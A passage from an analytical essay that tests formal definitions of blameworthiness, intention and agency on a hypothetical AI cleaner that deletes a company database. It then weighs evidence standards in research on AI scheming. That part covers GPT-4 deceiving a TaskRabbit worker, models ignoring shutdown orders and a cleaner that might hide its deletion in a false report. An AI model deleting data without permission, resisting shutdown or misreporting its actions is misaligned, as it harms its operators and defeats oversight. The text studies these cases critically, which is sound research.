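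The first step is to ask how much more likely an action *a* made the bad outcome φ than an alternative *a′* would have:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

The second step reduces the blame if the alternative would have been more costly, since people don't usually blame someone for refusing to die to save another person. With *c* for cost, the degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

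N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The overall degree is the highest value among the alternatives.

For the cleaner, the chance of permanent loss was 0.1 if it deleted the database and 0 if it compressed the logs or did nothing. Suppose compressing the logs has a cost of 2, the other options have no cost and N is 10. The cleaner's blameworthiness for the loss is then 0.1 × 8/10 = 0.08 relative to compressing the logs and 0.1 relative to doing nothing. The overall degree is the higher figure, 0.1. The cleaner is also blameworthy to degree 1 for the interruption to service, because deleting the database was certain to cause one. These figures are the same for both endings.

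Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call blameworthiness in this sense "purely prospective". Moral responsibility also requires causation, which depends on what happened. A permanent loss occurred in only one of the two versions, and the cleaner caused it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes use the probabilities an agent should have had instead of the agent's own. A drunk driver, for example, may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who hasn't read the warnings about a drug may think it safe. If the cleaner had ignored a log showing that the last three backups failed, 0.1 would be too low.

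Their definition of praise instead compares the action with a default, such as doing nothing, and excludes outcomes the agent didn't intend. If the deletion removed a hidden virus, the cleaner would get no praise, even though it is fully blameworthy for an interruption it also didn't intend. Praise and blame can therefore differ even when the agent's beliefs and goals are the same.

### What the system intended

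Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking what would remove the agent's reason for acting. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so their growth is what she intends. In general, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other course of action would make the other course just as good. In simplified symbols,

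E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

Here π is what the agent does, π̂ is an alternative, U is the agent's utility and Y is a set of outcomes. Y must contain no unnecessary outcomes, which excludes side effects. The full definition also limits each outcome to the circumstances in which the agent brings it about.

Suppose the cleaner gets 10 units of utility for freeing the space and none for keeping or losing the data. Deleting the database is then worth 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the space were certain to become free anyway, doing nothing would also be worth 10, so the cleaner intended to free the space. If the permanent loss were certain but the disk stayed full, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so it didn't intend the loss. It did intend to remove the database from the disk, as a means of freeing the space.

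Ward and colleagues adopt several requirements from the legal scholar Hal Ashton, including that "Intent is not dependent on success." The cleaner's intentions are the same in both endings. But whether an agent intentionally *caused* something can still depend on luck. If a program deletes the database in order to destroy the data, it intentionally causes a permanent loss only if the backup is corrupt. Its reason for acting is the same even if the backup works.

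The definition also departs from ordinary usage, since people often call a foreseen harmful side effect intentional. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. By this definition, he doesn't intend to destroy the car. The legal concept of indirect intent is broader and includes side effects that are almost certain. It would cover the interruption to the company's service, but hardly a loss with a probability of 0.1.

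To apply the definition without looking inside a system, Ward and colleagues fix an outcome and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If Γ(M) is how the system behaves in situation M, then it intended Y if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed)

again with nothing unnecessary in Y. They prove that this test agrees with the first definition if the system always chooses the best policy for its goals, whatever the researcher changes, and only changes policy when that brings a strictly better result.

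The test can show that a system succeeded at something it never intended. In CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, the coin is normally at the far right of the level. One trained program reliably reached it there. But when researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour when the coin was moved.

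Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for medical help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin for anyone not allergic. The change suggests that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help.

Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The researchers suggest that the extra sentence, by naming the explosive, may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. Changing a prompt to hold one outcome fixed can also change other things, and tests of the cleaner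 would have the same problem.

### Whether the system would have adapted

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. The central condition is

P(π | do(m)) ≠ P(π | do(m′))

where π is now the system's decision rule, and *m* and *m′* are two ways in which the world could respond to its actions. "Do" means that a researcher sets the response deliberately, and that the system has a chance to learn about it. The difference must also disappear when the system's decision no longer affects anything, which shows that the system was adapting for the sake of the consequences.

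Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice, with a square on either side. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If a researcher moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned this will go left. But a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if someone widens the pipe. Kenton and colleagues point out that a criterion based only on what a system actually does could mistake such a rock for an agent.

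A researcher could test the cleaner by telling it that the database is on a different disk, so deleting the database would free no space on the full disk. The cleaner passes if it then leaves the database alone, and the script fails if it keeps deleting the largest file it can reach. The fault in last night's backup doesn't affect the result, because the cleaner didn't know about it and so couldn't adapt to it.

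The results also depend on what the researcher counts as part of the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent on its own, only together with the process that created it. They treat most trained programs the same way, because such programs stop adapting when training ends. The cleaner may be an exception, since a language model can adapt to new information in its prompt. The test in a rival proposal, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), is whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as solving a decision problem under uncertainty, regardless of how the system came about.

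The table applies the criteria to the cleaner, assuming that it does adapt.

| Criterion | Data lost for good | Data restored |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Agent | Agent |
| Floridi and Sanders, at the administrator's level | Agent | Agent |
| Moral threshold on records lost | Evil | Good, if it crosses no other threshold |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, blameworthiness for permanent loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
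| Ward and colleagues | Intended to free space, not to lose data | The same |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent | Agent |

### Why results still matter

A criterion can be independent of the outcome in this sense even if people need results to apply it. People have to watch what a program does to tell how well the intentional stance predicts its behavior. Kenton and colleagues note that a researcher has to observe many rounds of a game, and strictly speaking an infinite number, to measure a decision rule.

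Suppose an engineer doesn't know whether the server was running the cleaner or the script, and considers them equally likely. The script was certain to delete the database, and the cleaner had a 0.25 probability of deleting it. The deletion lowers the probability that it was the cleaner from 0.5 to 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2. Finding out that the backup was corrupt shouldn't change this figure, because whether the data could be recovered is evidence about the backup, not about which program was running.

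A single deletion is also weaker evidence than a good experiment. Engineers can copy a server, change one detail and run the same program again, which is impossible with a human employee. They could move the database, free the space in advance or supply a warning about the backups, and they would learn far more from the results than from the size of the loss.

### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. To apply these four conditions, an observer has to decide where the boundary lies, which causes to include in the model, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

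Goals are difficult to infer from behaviour alone because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour also fits a goal that values every result equally. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or useful predictions.

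These choices can change the judgement of the cleaner. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out the thing a system values, their method will label one of that thing's causes as the goal instead. A model that includes the deletion but not the free space would therefore make the cleaner seem to want to destroy the database for its own sake. Similarly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that a person who stops a trolley by diverting it into someone intends only the collision if the model separates the collision from the death, but intends the death if it doesn't. If a model of the server treats "deleted" and "gone for good" as the same event, the cleaner intended the permanent loss.

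Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. Dennett would answer that some frames predict better than others. He held that beliefs are objective facts, but people can detect them only by adopting the intentional stance and seeing whether it works.

A criterion of agency can depend on the frame without depending on the outcome. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, but neither figure depends on whether the train arrives on time. The danger is that people will choose the frame after they know the result. If the boundary includes the backup system, the restored database looks like the work of a well-designed system that corrects its own mistakes. A company could include the backup system after a recovery but draw the boundary around the language model alone after a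 loss. It can't do this if it has to define the system before running it.

### Stable but useless

A criterion of agency should distinguish between systems and help someone decide what to do, as well as being stable. Calling everything an agent gives the same answer for both endings, but it doesn't distinguish the cleaner from the script, or either of them from a rock. If the cleaner adapts to consequences, the administrator may be able to prevent another deletion by telling it that customer data matters, whereas with the script, someone has to rewrite the rule.

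Some of the formal tests lose this usefulness in the cases where people need it. The thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, but so would nearly any tool and its makers, so the result only confirms that people are agents. The method of Kenton and colleagues also has trouble with agents that share a goal. In their example of a robot that helps a human, it assigns all the decisions to a single agent. The administrator and the cleaner both wanted free space, so the method might treat them as one agent too, which would not help anyone divide responsibility between them.

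### How much evidence an accusation needs

The most serious dispute about the intentions of AI systems concerns scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that many claims about scheming go beyond the evidence. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers collected such moments without checking how often they would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

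Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for often relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in unjustified mental terms. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Fewer people mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, so they may simply have been following instructions.

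They also suspect that menacing stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down will sometimes ignore the order to shut down. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver similarly, but nobody would see that as a threat to humanity.

Suppose the cleaner reports afterwards that it removed "temporary files". It may be hiding the deletion, or it may have lost track of what it deleted. Summerfield and colleagues would count the report as deception only with evidence that the cleaner still had an accurate record of what it had deleted. A researcher could ask it about the deletion in a separate test, and check whether it misreports harmless deletions just as often. If it does, the false report is poor evidence of concealment. Neither check depends on whether the company recovered the data.

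Defenders of the research can accept most of this and still object that one example is enough to settle some claims. If a developer says that its model never deletes data without permission, a single unauthorized deletion refutes the claim. A sufficiently sophisticated plan can also show that a model has a capability, even if the model produces such a plan only once. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can reveal risks, but say that researchers need to repeat the observation to learn whether it reflects a lasting tendency. For example, a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, but one who keeps doing so is probably cheating.

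The two sides disagree more sharply about mental language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor who is willing to betray friends on stage, which is little evidence of what the actor is like. But if a model plays the same helpful assistant in nearly every conversation, users deal with that character, and it may be useful to describe what the character believes and wants. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning beliefs. By Dennett's criterion, describing the assistant in mental terms is justified if it helps us predict what the assistant will do in new situations. An invented scenario that leaves the model only one way to reach its goal is a poor test of whether it does.

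Another reply is that scheming could be so catastrophic that researchers should accept weaker evidence of it. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the importance of a conclusion shouldn't affect how people assess the evidence for it. They are right about belief, but a precaution can be justified even when the harm is unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the cleaner conceals deletions, that concealment would cost the company $1 million, and that a $10,000 log the cleaner can't edit would prevent it. The expected loss is $50,000, so the company should pay for the log even while believing that the cleaner is probably honest.

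### Applying a criterion consistently

People can apply the same criterion differently depending on the outcome they know about. The formula for blameworthiness doesn't include the outcome, but a reviewer has to decide what probability the cleaner should have given to a corrupt backup. A reviewer who knows that the data is gone might choose 0.3, and one who knows that the company recovered it might choose 0.1. Relative to doing nothing, the cleaner's blameworthiness is then 0.3 in one review and 0.1 in the other. The strawberry farmer experiment suggests that this would happen, because people who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely all along.

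The other criteria also require judgement. Reviewers have to choose the alternatives, the boundary and the level of description, and Ward and colleagues admit that it can be hard to say whether a language model's response has meaningfully changed. Knowing about a disaster could influence any of these decisions without the reviewer noticing.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that a criterion is stable across outcomes. If a company counted a program as an agent whenever it permanently destroyed data, every reviewer would reach the same answer, but that answer would depend entirely on whether a backup existed. Reviewers who use the intentional stance might disagree about how well it predicts the program's behavior, even though the criterion doesn't refer to the outcome.

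Researchers could test whether knowing the outcome changes reviewers' choices by giving three groups identical records of what the cleaner knew and did. One group would be told that the data was lost, another that it was restored, and the third nothing about the outcome. All reviewers would choose the probabilities, alternatives and boundary before calculating anything. If the groups chose differently, researchers would know which choices to set in advance or leave to people who don't know the outcome.
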